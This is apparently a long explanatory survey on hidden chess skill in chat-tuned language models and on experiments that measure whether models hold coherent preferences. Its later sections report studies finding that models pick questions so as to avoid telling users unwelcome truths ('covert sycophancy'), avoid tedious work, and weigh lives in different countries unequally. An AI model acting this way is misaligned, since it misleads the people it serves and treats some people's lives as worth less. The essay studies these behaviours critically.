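Suppose two models choose equally good moves whenever their moves are legal, and each would score 50% against some opponent if it never made an illegal move. The software counts a model's first illegal move as a loss, so the model with a 5% error rate scores about 6%, and the one with a 0.25% error rate scores about 45%. On the Elo scale, these scores put the models 465 and 33 points below the opponent, a gap of more than 430 points due entirely to illegal moves.

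In Acher's tests, gpt-3.5-turbo played 30 games against Stockfish, and 28 of them (93%) ended in illegal output. This is close to the 87% expected from a 5% error rate per move over 40 moves. The comparison is only rough, because Acher used different prompts and the games were not all 40 moves long.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model made no illegal moves in half of its games and made them 10% of the time in the other half, the average rate would still be 5%, but the model would finish 51% of its games without an illegal move. Real errors probably cluster somewhat, for example in long games with unusual positions.

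Letting the model try again after an illegal move would also change the result. If the two tries were independent, an illegal-move rate of 5% would fall to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, the same as the completion model's rate with Black. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a model that has lost track of a piece often repeats its mistake.

### Fine-tuning the chat model on chess

If the skill is hidden, light training on chess should bring it out. The MATS researchers describe the usual reasoning, which follows the elicitation theory. Fine-tuning only has to connect the prompt to the parts of the network that already choose chess moves, which is much easier than teaching chess. After that, further progress is much harder, so models fine-tuned with different sensible prompts should reach about the same level.

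One test used best-of-N fine-tuning, in which the model proposes several moves in a position and then trains on the best of them. Researchers fine-tuned the model separately for each prompt.

As predicted, fine-tuning removed most of the differences between the whole-game prompts, and the five resulting models usually chose the same moves. The models trained on move-by-move prompts formed a separate group that made more illegal moves. They also agreed with the whole-game models less often than the original chat model did when given a whole-game prompt. Fine-tuning on move-by-move prompts therefore brought out less of the shared behavior than switching to a whole-game prompt without training.

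Every fine-tuned model started from the same weights, and those weights produced better moves with a whole-game prompt. The move-by-move models had therefore failed to use a skill that was there. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on chess and sees little improvement could be wrong to conclude that chat training erased the skill.

However, none of the fine-tuned models played legal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The researchers concluded that either the chat format or the chat tuning was the cause. This leaves out the possibility that the two models had learned different amounts of chess in pretraining.

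A commenter named Fabien thought the title claimed too much. He wrote that the researchers might not have trained for long enough. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge amount of chess in one exact notation, he added, so an unfamiliar format could make it perform worse, as GPT-4 does when it has to write in code. He also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a very small LoRA adapter. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which may not be enough to change how a model processes a game. Another commenter pointed out that small details of fine-tuning, even the random seed, can greatly affect the result.

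A secondhand report describes a more successful attempt. In a comment on a post about language models and chess by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, a reader mentioned a tweet by an OpenAI employee who had worked on the problem. Dynomight understood the tweet to mean that 100 examples were enough to bring the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. This would be strong evidence for a hidden skill, since 100 examples can hardly teach a network to play chess. But the report relies on dynomight's reading of the tweet and doesn't describe the prompt, the examples or the measure of performance, and the MATS researchers got a different result.

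### Thirteen models against the weakest Stockfish

A blog post by dynomight revived interest in the question in November 2024. According to *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its lowest difficulty and found a huge difference between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and all the others. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes giving the same query to a range of models, beginning with a small version of Meta's Llama.

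dynomight offered four possible explanations:

- Large enough base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on more chess games.
- Some transformer architectures (the internal designs of these networks) are better suited to chess than others.
- Different types of training data "compete", presumably because a network has limited capacity and learns chess less well when it has more of other things to learn.

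The base and chat versions of other companies' models differed much less than OpenAI's did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that tuning destroys chess skill, because almost none of those models could play well to begin with. If a base model loses nearly every game to the weakest Stockfish, its chat version can't do much worse, whatever tuning has done to its skill.

The prompt further weakens this comparison. A commenter on the forum post noticed that dynomight had given the base models instructions, although base models are normally tested by giving them text to continue. Some of them might have played better from a plain game record. The commenter suggested that with a fairer prompt, the difference between base and chat models might be better evidence of what RLHF does.

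The data explanation fits the differences between companies better. Willison thought no other company's models had shown any talent for chess because OpenAI had included stronger players' games in pretraining. Another commenter guessed that chess made up 1% to 4% of the documents in OpenAI's training data, but a smaller share of the text because game records are short. Nobody outside the company could check that figure. A difference in data also can't explain why the same model plays so differently when the prompt changes.

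One reader of the blog post bet that OpenAI was cheating by having gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct secretly consult a chess engine. This is unlikely, because the model occasionally attempted illegal moves in Acher's games, which even a weakened engine doesn't do.

### Three examples and a repeated game

While readers were still proposing theories, dynomight announced that no one had found the correct explanation. In a second post, published within days of the first, dynomight mainly blamed the chat format. Willison reports that dynomight got GPT-4o, a later OpenAI chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by changing the prompt. The two most effective changes were adding just three examples of a game position with a legal move as the answer, and having the model repeat all the moves of the game before adding a new one.

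Neither change affects the weights, so GPT-4o must already have had the skill it showed with the better prompt. Its tuning can't have erased that skill, though it may have erased more. This is the clearest evidence from these years that a large part of a chat model's weakness at chess can come from how it is prompted.

Examples helped in dynomight's test but hurt in the MATS one, and the two sets of examples were different. The MATS prompt listed three moves without the games they belonged to, and one of the moves was badly written. dynomight's examples paired an input with an answer, so they demonstrated the whole task. They may also have suggested a competent player, which would fit the idea that a tuned model no longer continues a strong game unless something in the prompt makes it do so.

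Repeating the game record could help because it in effect turns the task back into completion. In a chat, the record is in the user's message, and the model's reply begins separately, where assistants usually write greetings and explanations. Once the model has copied "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3." into its reply, the text just before the next move looks like the game records in its pretraining data. Willison describes the repetition as a way for the model to reconstruct the state of the board.

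In the Hacker News discussion of the second post, a commenter called unoti suggested a different explanation, that repeating the moves gives the model more time and space to think. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a longer reply lets it do more calculation before it commits to a move. One could separate the two explanations by having the model copy an unrelated text of the same length. If its chess still improved, the extra calculation would be responsible, but if only copying the game helped, the content of the record would be.

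Others in the discussion suggested having the model draw the board or explain its plan before each move. This might also improve its chess, but the improvement would be harder to interpret. A model that plays better after analyzing the position may have found a new way to solve the problem rather than recovered the skill a base model uses to predict the next move directly.

According to the discussion, dynomight's software also allowed up to ten tries at a legal move before playing a random one. With ten independent tries, even a model that chooses an illegal move 25% of the time would almost never need the random move. Models that lost badly under this rule must have been choosing poor legal moves or repeatedly failing in the same positions. So the 40-move calculation can't explain their results, and the better prompts must have done more for GPT-4o than prevent occasional illegal moves.

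Dynomight's comparison could not show how much tuning had weakened GPT-4o's chess. GPT-4o nearly caught up with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but that is an older model with instruction tuning of its own, not GPT-4o's base model. If GPT-4o's base model played at 2200 and the chat model reached 1700 with the best prompt, tuning could have lowered the rating by 500 points even though the chat model looked almost equal to the older one. These ratings are invented, but dynomight could not rule them out without access to GPT-4o's base model.

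### A base model and the chat model made from it

A chat model can be compared with its own base model only if the developer releases both. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) built such a pair in *ChessGPT*. They trained RedPajama-3B-base, an openly available language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on chess material that included 17.5 million games from Lichess, 440,000 games by professionals and 3 million games between engines, along with puzzles, books, forum posts and annotated games. They called the result ChessGPT-Base, then fine-tuned it on questions and conversations to make ChessGPT-Chat.

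Both versions had therefore seen the same chess before the chat tuning, so the chess in their pretraining data can't explain any differences between them. The tuning data included general conversations, 410,000 chess conversations from Reddit, and about 4,000 chess instructions with answers written by GPT-4.

In one test, the models had to name a square that a given piece could legally move to. In another, they had to convert the game record into a description of the whole board, and were scored on how closely their text matched the correct description. Other tests measured whether the models could tell which side was ahead and find a move that gives immediate checkmate.

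| Test | ChessGPT-Base | ChessGPT-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Legal destination, long real games | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Legal destination, long synthetic games | 92.8% | 85.1% |
| Description of the board, long real games | 95.4% | 82.7% |
| Which side is ahead, plain prompt | 43.1% | 52.8% |
| Which side is ahead, prompt ending in "{" | 53.7% | 53.5% |
| Checkmate in one, plain prompt | 26.5% | 59.4% |
| Checkmate in one, prompt announcing the checkmate | 71.4% | 56.8% |

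In annotated games, the comment after a curly bracket often contains a judgment of the position. With the plain prompt, chat tuning seems to have improved the model's judgment by almost ten percentage points, but with the bracket added, the base model does just as well. The base model could already evaluate the positions, but the prompt had to indicate that an evaluation should come next.

The checkmate results change even more with the prompt. The researchers sometimes added a comment in curly brackets saying that White or Black could give checkmate in one move. The chat model found more than twice as many checkmates as the base model without this comment, but the base model was ahead by almost 15 points when it was included. An experimenter who used only one of these prompts would have concluded either that chat tuning greatly improves chess or that it does considerable harm.

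When each model gets its better prompt, the base model still leads by 71.4% to 59.4%. Chat training may have removed some skill, or another prompt may suit the chat model better. The results also depend on the scoring method. The table counts exact matches with the correct move. When Feng and colleagues scored the same task as multiple choice, the comment raised the base model's score from 13.6% to 66.1%, while the chat model scored 15.4% without it and 11.3% with it.

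The best evidence that chat training removed some of the skill comes from tests of keeping track of the board. In long synthetic games, the chat model's error rate was 14.9%, about twice the base model's 7.2%. In long real games, it was almost as good as the base model at naming a legal square but much worse at writing out the whole board. Feng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between conversational ability and tracking the game. Overwriting the skill would explain these results, but they didn't look for a prompt that restored the chat model's performance, so the skill may have been hidden instead.

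Another test measured whether the base model adjusts its play to the ratings in the prompt. Each move received a score based on how often it led to a win in the data, and choosing moves at random would score about 50%. The model scored 59.4% when the prompt gave ratings of 700 to 1000, 59.8% when it gave ratings of 2700 to 3000, and 58.9% and 59.6% for two groups of ratings in between. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so these scores are indistinguishable.

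ChessGPT-Base had thus learned something like an average way of playing, even though its training records listed ratings. Maia-2 and Allie do adjust to ratings, but their designers gave them a dedicated rating input. If stated ratings don't affect a base model's play, tuning can't weaken its chess by changing how it responds to them. The model might still infer a player's strength from the quality of the moves, as Karvonen's small network did. The score may also be too crude to detect a modest change in style.

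ChessGPT-Chat had only supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers left RLHF for future work. Whatever harm the table shows therefore happened without RLHF.

### How to separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with a base model that plays chess well from game records, since tuning can't remove or hide a skill the model never had. The experimenters would keep one copy unchanged, give another supervised fine-tuning on conversations, and give a third the same fine-tuning followed by RLHF. Neither kind of tuning would include chess. All three copies would then play from identical positions, once with the game written as a plain record and once as a conversation, under the same rules for sampling and illegal moves.

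Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Tuned copy, plain game record | Tuned copy, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning overwrote the skill | Worse than the base model | Worse than the base model |
| The chat format fails to call up the skill | As good as the base model | Worse than with the plain record |
| The models saw different amounts of chess | As good as the base model | As good as the base model in the same format |
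| The tuned model no longer continues a strong game | Worse, unless the prompt suggests strong players | Worse, unless the prompt suggests strong players |

Comparing the second copy with the third would show what RLHF adds to fine-tuning. A fourth copy, given extra supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF, would show whether any further training has the same effect. The unchanged copy should also play in the conversation format. If it plays as badly there as the tuned copies do, the problem is the format rather than the tuning.

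People who discussed the earlier results suggested parts of such an experiment. Fabien proposed training a model from scratch on half chess and half web text, so that researchers would know exactly how much chess it had seen and could adjust all of its weights in later fine-tuning. A commenter on dynomight's first post suggested testing a version of Mistral 7B that seemed to have had instruction tuning but no RLHF. The experiment would be worth repeating with several model families, since tuning doesn't always make chess worse. An instruction-tuned Qwen model from Alibaba later beat its own base model.

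If a tuned copy played badly with every prompt, the experimenters could train it on a few hundred game records and see how quickly it recovered. They would also need to train a similar model that had never seen chess on the same records. If only the tuned copy became a strong player, it must have kept most of the skill, because so few games would not have been enough to teach it.

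## 2025–2026: measuring whether a model's choices are coherent

A perfect predictor of text can have cyclic preferences, as the example of the three authors showed, but we need experiments to find out whether real models do. Later researchers have mostly built on or disputed *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues), which first appeared in February 2025. It concludes that large language models have coherent preferences, that more capable models have more coherent ones, and that these preferences amount to value systems.

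### From A-or-B answers to a utility function

The researchers put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed the model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. If the model chose the kayak in 15 of the 20 answers, they recorded its probability as 0.75.

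Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each, so the researchers used 8,965. A program began with random pairs and fitted rough utilities to the answers. It then favoured pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had not come up often. Similarly, a chess organiser who wants accurate ratings pairs players of about the same strength.

To turn the probabilities into utilities, they used a random utility model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve instead of a fixed number, with a mean μ and a variance σ², because a model may answer the same question differently on different tries. The probability of choosing x over y is then

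P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. The formula is much like the Elo formula, except that each outcome also has its own variance.

For example, GPT-4o consistently chose $10,000 over a car. Suppose the money has a mean utility of 1.2 and the car 0.2, each with a variance of 0.125. The means differ by 1 and the square root of the summed variances is 0.5, so the predicted probability of choosing the money is Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2), or about 98%. If a smaller sum had the same mean utility as the car, the predicted probability would be 50%.

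The researchers fitted the 500 means and 500 variances to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the recorded ones, then tested the result on pairs they had left out. They measured accuracy as the share of these pairs in which the model had more often chosen the outcome with the higher mean. This measure ignores how strong each preference is, so even the earlier mixture in which 80% of authors share a ranking would get a perfect score.

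### How well the utilities fit

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models, 18 with open weights and five proprietary. The utilities predicted 92.0% of the GPT-4o choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered "A" or "B" at random.

GPT-4o's average confidence, the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome, was 90.3%. The random program scored 58.7% rather than 50% because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly.

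The researchers sampled sets of three outcomes to estimate how often cycles occur. They write that the rate falls below 1% for the largest models. They give GPT-4o's rate as a base-10 logarithm, −1.61, which is about 2.5%. Either rate is low, since tossing a coin for each of the three choices would produce a cycle one time in four.

All these measures improved with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.76 for the accuracy of the utilities, 0.87 for confidence and −0.79 for cycles. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as coherent values emerging with scale. But part of the trend could arise because some small models can't reliably match letters to options. Such a model will do badly on MMLU and will also answer the preference questions inconsistently, whatever its preferences.

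They also tested choices between gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. For a fully coherent agent, the utility of a gamble equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. More capable models came closer to this (the correlation between MMLU score and the size of the error was −0.87). The result held, though less strongly, when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, such as the chance that a particular party will win the next presidential election.

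We can't learn much from these results about prediction alone, because the researchers list no base models. In their appendix, they name 33 models that they used for most of the experiments and describe them all as chat models. They found that the utilities of more capable models resembled one another, and they suspect overlapping pretraining data is the reason. But developers also tune their chat models toward similar goals, which could have the same effect.

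### Wording and option order

To check whether the rankings were stable across wordings, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages. They also added typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue, and placed the question after long extracts from software engineering work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. This answers the simplest form of the objection for two models from one developer. Even with a high correlation, though, the models' answers could still change on pairs whose utilities are close.

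Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability with a different method. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Sometimes they reversed the order of the answer scale, or had the model reply with the words of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more, on average, than the standard deviation between countries in people's answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

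The two findings are compatible because a fitted ranking can be stable even when individual answers are not. Each survey answer is taken on its own, so a shift caused by the layout directly changes the result. In the forced-choice study, each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs, and each pair was shown in both orders, so many such shifts cancel out in the fitted utilities.

This averaging can hide the effect of option order. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GPT-4o always answers "A" to express indifference when it has no other way to do so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern with "B". For a wide range of models, counting such cases as 50–50 also made the utilities better at predicting choices left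 out of the fitting.

The car example supports their reading, because the habit appears at an intermediate price, where one would expect indifference. But an ordinary bias toward the first option would produce the same pattern. Suppose being listed first is worth 200 Elo points. If two options are equally good, the model picks the first one 76% of the time. If one option is better by 200 points, the model picks it 91% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The bias shows most clearly when the options are close, and averaging over both orders removes most of it, whether or not it expresses indifference. Which explanation is right therefore hardly matters for ranking outcomes, but it matters more for a system in use, which is normally given the options in only one order.

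When Khan and colleagues let models say they were indifferent, the main findings about how models value lives in different countries did not replicate. A model may always choose lives in Nigeria over lives in the United States when it has to choose, yet call them equal when it can. The random utility model would record a strong preference in the first case because it measures strength by consistency, but a person who always calls heads is just as consistent without caring how the coin lands. However, developers tune chat models to say that all lives are equal, so "no preference" might itself be a learned answer that hides a real preference.

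### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The results that attracted Khan and colleagues' attention are what Mazeika and colleagues call exchange rates. They asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, a measures how much the model responds to a larger number, and b is the country's starting level. Two options are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

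N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. When someone asks the model directly, it may answer that it does not value one country's people above another's.

The exchange rate depends on a, the model's response to numbers, as well as on the gap in b between countries. Suppose that b is 1.15 higher for Japan than for the United States. The exchange rate is then about 3 to 1 if a is 1, 10 to 1 if a is 0.5, and 100 to 1 if a is 0.25. A model that largely ignores whether an option involves ten people or a hundred will therefore appear to value some lives far less than others. Ignoring numbers in this way is also a fault, but it is different from having a strong bias against Americans.

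The wording of the question adds to the doubt, because the prompt describes the options as observations about the world without saying what the world was like before. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model which assumes cancer has already been cured might place little value on news of a cure. Similarly, a model could treat news of lives saved in a poor country as a sign of better hospitals there. An experimenter could check the exchange rate by asking the model directly to choose between saving ten American lives and saving one Japanese life, presenting the options in both orders and letting the model answer that it is indifferent.

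### Consistent rankings, inconsistent amounts

Ranking outcomes consistently is easier than assigning them consistent numbers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Cornell and Georgia Tech asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay for one. They then looked for the utility function that best fit the answers, but even that function left large inconsistencies.

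Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay $300 for a direct flight and $200 for one with a stop, but only $60 to change from the flight with a stop to the direct one. The first two answers imply that the direct flight is worth $100 more, and the third implies $60, so no single set of values fits all three. A test of rankings would not detect this, because all three answers imply that the direct flight is better.

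Ford and colleagues asked the model what a person would want, not what it would prefer itself, so their result doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*. But it shows that a model can lack a single utility function for a task in which developers have begun to rely on one. For example, an AI agent that books flights might estimate its user's utilities from judgments like these and spend the user's money accordingly.

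Researchers can also study forced choices without sampling many answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster use the network's raw scores for the tokens that name the options. The difference between two scores gives the odds of one answer over the other. With people, an experimenter can only estimate those odds by asking repeatedly. Buchanan and Foster then use the model's forced choices to compute six indices of how closely it follows the axioms of utility theory. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), they found that every model avoided risk in economic decisions, but some did so much more than others. Using raw scores measures a model's answers more exactly but doesn't show what produces them.

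### Does a coherent ranking imply wanting?

A coherent ranking is not enough to show that a system wants something, as the program that plays the alphabetically first chess move illustrated. Mazeika and colleagues say that they use "utility" in its technical sense, as a compact description of choices. But they also write that AIs are acquiring goals and values of their own, which go beyond repeating biases in the training data. To support this stronger claim, they need evidence that the ranking does more than summarise answers to questions about preferences.

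Researchers trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from a network's activations as it read a description of that outcome. The probes did little better than chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion their predictions came close to the fitted utilities. As with Karvonen's chess probes, this shows that the network contains the information. But a network would also need that information to predict how people would rate a kayak and an asteroid strike, so the probes can't establish whether the ranking is the model's own or its prediction of people's.

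They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore also predicts answers to open-ended questions, whereas the alphabetical program's ranking would not. But these answers are still only statements about what the model would do.

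Another test looked at whether models value outcomes for what they lead to. In one story, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then is either promoted or burns out. More capable models gave utilities to Bob's efforts that better matched the value of the likely results. The match was much worse when the researchers replaced the realistic odds with unrealistic ones, under which hard work made promotion less likely. This could mean that the models value means for the sake of ends, or equally that they were trained on a lot of text about careers and learned that people approve of hard work.

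In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers told a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to answer as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. The weights were the same, so changing the character was enough to produce a very different ranking. The ranking the model gives when nobody assigns it a character may therefore belong to the Assistant. That ranking could still be important, since the Assistant is what most people use.

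### Offering a model what it prefers

If a person badly wants something, offering it as a reward usually makes her try harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They first repeated the utility procedure with seven chat models and four kinds of outcome: political policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%.

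Next, they had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese to English. Each task was part of a competition, and in the prompt they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in another. Three AI judges, who didn't see the promises, compared the two resulting pieces of work in both orders.

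The judges preferred the work done for the more valued outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. To make sure that the models could vary their effort and that the judges could detect it, the researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

| First version against second | First version judged better | 95% interval |
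|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to do excellent work, against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Reward that funds something harmful, against no reward | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models wrote better when the prompt told them to and worse when the reward was harmful, but their rankings of outcomes did not affect how well they wrote. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking in forced choices is not evidence that the preferred outcomes work as incentives for the model.

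This is the most direct evidence against treating fitted utilities as wants. But a model could prefer one beneficiary and still write equally good essays for all of them, just as a doctor may hope that one patient rather than another wins the lottery and still treat both equally well. Developers might also have tuned their models to work equally well whoever benefits. And the models had no reason to believe the sponsor was real, although they had no reason to believe in the harmful reward either, and that did change their work.

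Preferences may affect what a model recommends more than how well it performs tasks. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The match with donation advice is unsurprising, because asking a model where to donate is similar to asking which outcome is better, the question used to measure its preferences.

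### Stated and enacted choices

Economists distinguish between the preferences people state and those their choices reveal. Someone may say in a survey that she prefers documentaries, then watch quiz shows every evening. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), by Gu, Wang and Han, applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a wider shift among researchers from survey questions toward choices of this kind.

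Wang and colleagues object that a detailed scenario is still hypothetical. Gu, Wang and Han asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then gave them a hypothetical scenario in which they controlled a runaway trolley. *AI Revealed Preferences* instead has the model choose between two tasks and then do the one it chose. It tests 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

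In the first experiment, each model made 900 choices between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For each task, the researchers fitted a curve to the probability of choosing the shorter version at different lengths and averaged it over a range of lengths. They then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. If a model chose the shorter version 70% of the time for tedious tasks and 40% for creative ones, the difference would be 0.3.

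Most models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious. This difference was larger in models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do. With so few models, the second correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The more capable reasoning models avoided long tedious tasks and also chose longer creative ones.

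In the second experiment, the model picked one of two questions and then answered it. The pool had 180 real questions from Quora in nine categories, such as explanations of concepts and relationship advice, and 20 "leisure" questions. To create the leisure questions, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had another model invent questions that would lead to similar answers. One was about what makes fungi so special.

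Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, followed by explanations of concepts and troubleshooting. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgments ranked near the bottom for all 20 models. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 Elo points apart, so a model would choose a question from the top category over one from the bottom about 97% of the time. The rankings were similar across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs.

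Wang and colleagues then used a larger set of 514 questions to estimate how particular features affect the choice. The last column of this table converts their Elo effects into the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise equal one without it:

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
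| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| The asker probably won't like an honest answer | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene language | −463 | 7% |

They call the third effect "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids telling someone an unwelcome truth by picking the other question. Each model labeled for itself which truths are unwelcome, and the size of the effect depends partly on those labels. The models agreed only moderately on them, and a model may be more likely to apply the "unwelcome" label to questions it tends to avoid. The general pattern remained when the researchers used the majority's labels instead.

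The third experiment used tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. The model chose one of two assignments from different sectors and began work on it. Professional, scientific and technical services scored highest. Manufacturing and health care were near the middle, and real estate, retail, and finance and insurance scored below average. Agreement between models was weaker here, with a median correlation of 0.53. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about the cutoff in advance.

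### What doing the task adds

Making a model carry out its choice rules out some empty answers, such as writing that it would love to sort 160 words and then not sorting them. In experiments with people, this design also gives participants a reason to choose honestly, because someone who hates sorting will regret a false answer. Wang and colleagues follow the same logic, but it depends on the participant minding the consequences, and whether a language model minds anything is the point in dispute.

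A text predictor would also behave consistently in this test, because once the first line of the reply is "B", the most likely continuation is task B. The enacted choice shows that a model's tendency to choose certain tasks extends to situations where the choice determines what it does next, which is useful to anyone who lets an AI agent pick its own work. Zhou and Ackerman's test is stricter because the ranking has to change behaviour that isn't itself a choice between the ranked options.

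Stated choices can cover more topics than enacted ones. An experimenter can ask a model about an asteroid strike or a carbon tax, but enacted choices of this kind are limited to work the model can do in a reply. Even where both methods are possible, their results may differ. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Yamin and colleagues that also measured revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence.

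Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose, and they take no position on whether a model has experiences. Their results show preferences in that sense. Showing preferences in a stronger sense would require evidence of what the model does when an obstacle, such as extra work, stands between it and the task it prefers.

### Coherence and capability again

The enacted choices were also more coherent in more capable models. On the Quora questions, a model's intelligence index had a correlation of −0.67 with the logarithm of its rate of cycles. The index also correlated with the strength of the model's preferences, at 0.51 on the Quora questions and 0.55 on the GDPval tasks. The Quora trends also appeared with six other measures of capability.

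Position bias accounts for some of this. When two GDPval tasks were equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of choosing the one listed first were 257 to 1. Each pair appeared in a random order, so a model that always takes the first option is choosing between the tasks at random, and a quarter of its triples will be cycles. *Utility Engineering* asked about every pair in both orders, so the same bias produces a tie.

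When Wang and colleagues removed models with a strong position bias, the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. The rank correlation, which uses only the models' order, was no longer statistically significant. For GDPval, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the reason.

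They are right that such a model is incoherent. But some of the improvement in capable models comes from reading both options before answering, which makes it weaker evidence that they have developed firmer values. Models that always or sometimes reason first had an average position bias of 101 Elo points on GDPval tasks, compared with 417 for the others. Having time to compare the options may be enough to explain that difference.

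### Preferences that training doesn't obviously explain

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers reward models for doing tedious work because customers want to automate it. Developers also have no evident reason to make a model dislike real estate. And one wouldn't expect a model tuned to help people to prefer musing about fungi over fixing someone's computer.

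The argument doesn't cover everything Wang and colleagues found. Developers tune models to like questions where an answer could help and to avoid those where it could do harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that models avoid unwelcome truths because of RLHF. In their view, developers trained models not to flatter users openly, and the tendency to please them now takes a less obvious form.

Tedium aversion may also come from training. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of the items in a list has a 45% chance of getting 80 items all correct, but only a 20% chance with 160. Rewards for correct answers could have taught the model a general tendency to choose the version of a task it is less likely to get wrong. That tendency would not apply to a joke about an acronym, which has no wrong answer. This is only a guess, since training seldom offers a choice between a short and a long list. One could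 test it by giving the model a tool that sorts words without error and seeing whether the aversion disappears.

The leisure result partly follows from the study's design. The researchers based the questions on what models write when left alone, then found that models choose to write about those things. The agreement is still informative because free writing and a forced choice are different situations. When the 20 models each wrote 20 essays on any subject, an AI annotator labelled 84% of the essays contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. The models differed much more when they were given a computer and free time instead. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The preference for reflection may therefore have more to do with how these models write essays than with how they prefer to spend free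 time in general.

It remains unclear why the models avoid real estate tasks. Each sector had only 20 tasks, and they may differ in length, clarity or the files they call for, so the models could be avoiding something other than property. Wang and colleagues accept that features they didn't label may drive some of the preferences. They also had no base models to test, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from pretraining and which from tuning.

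## 2025–2026: how much of a model's preferences comes from pretraining

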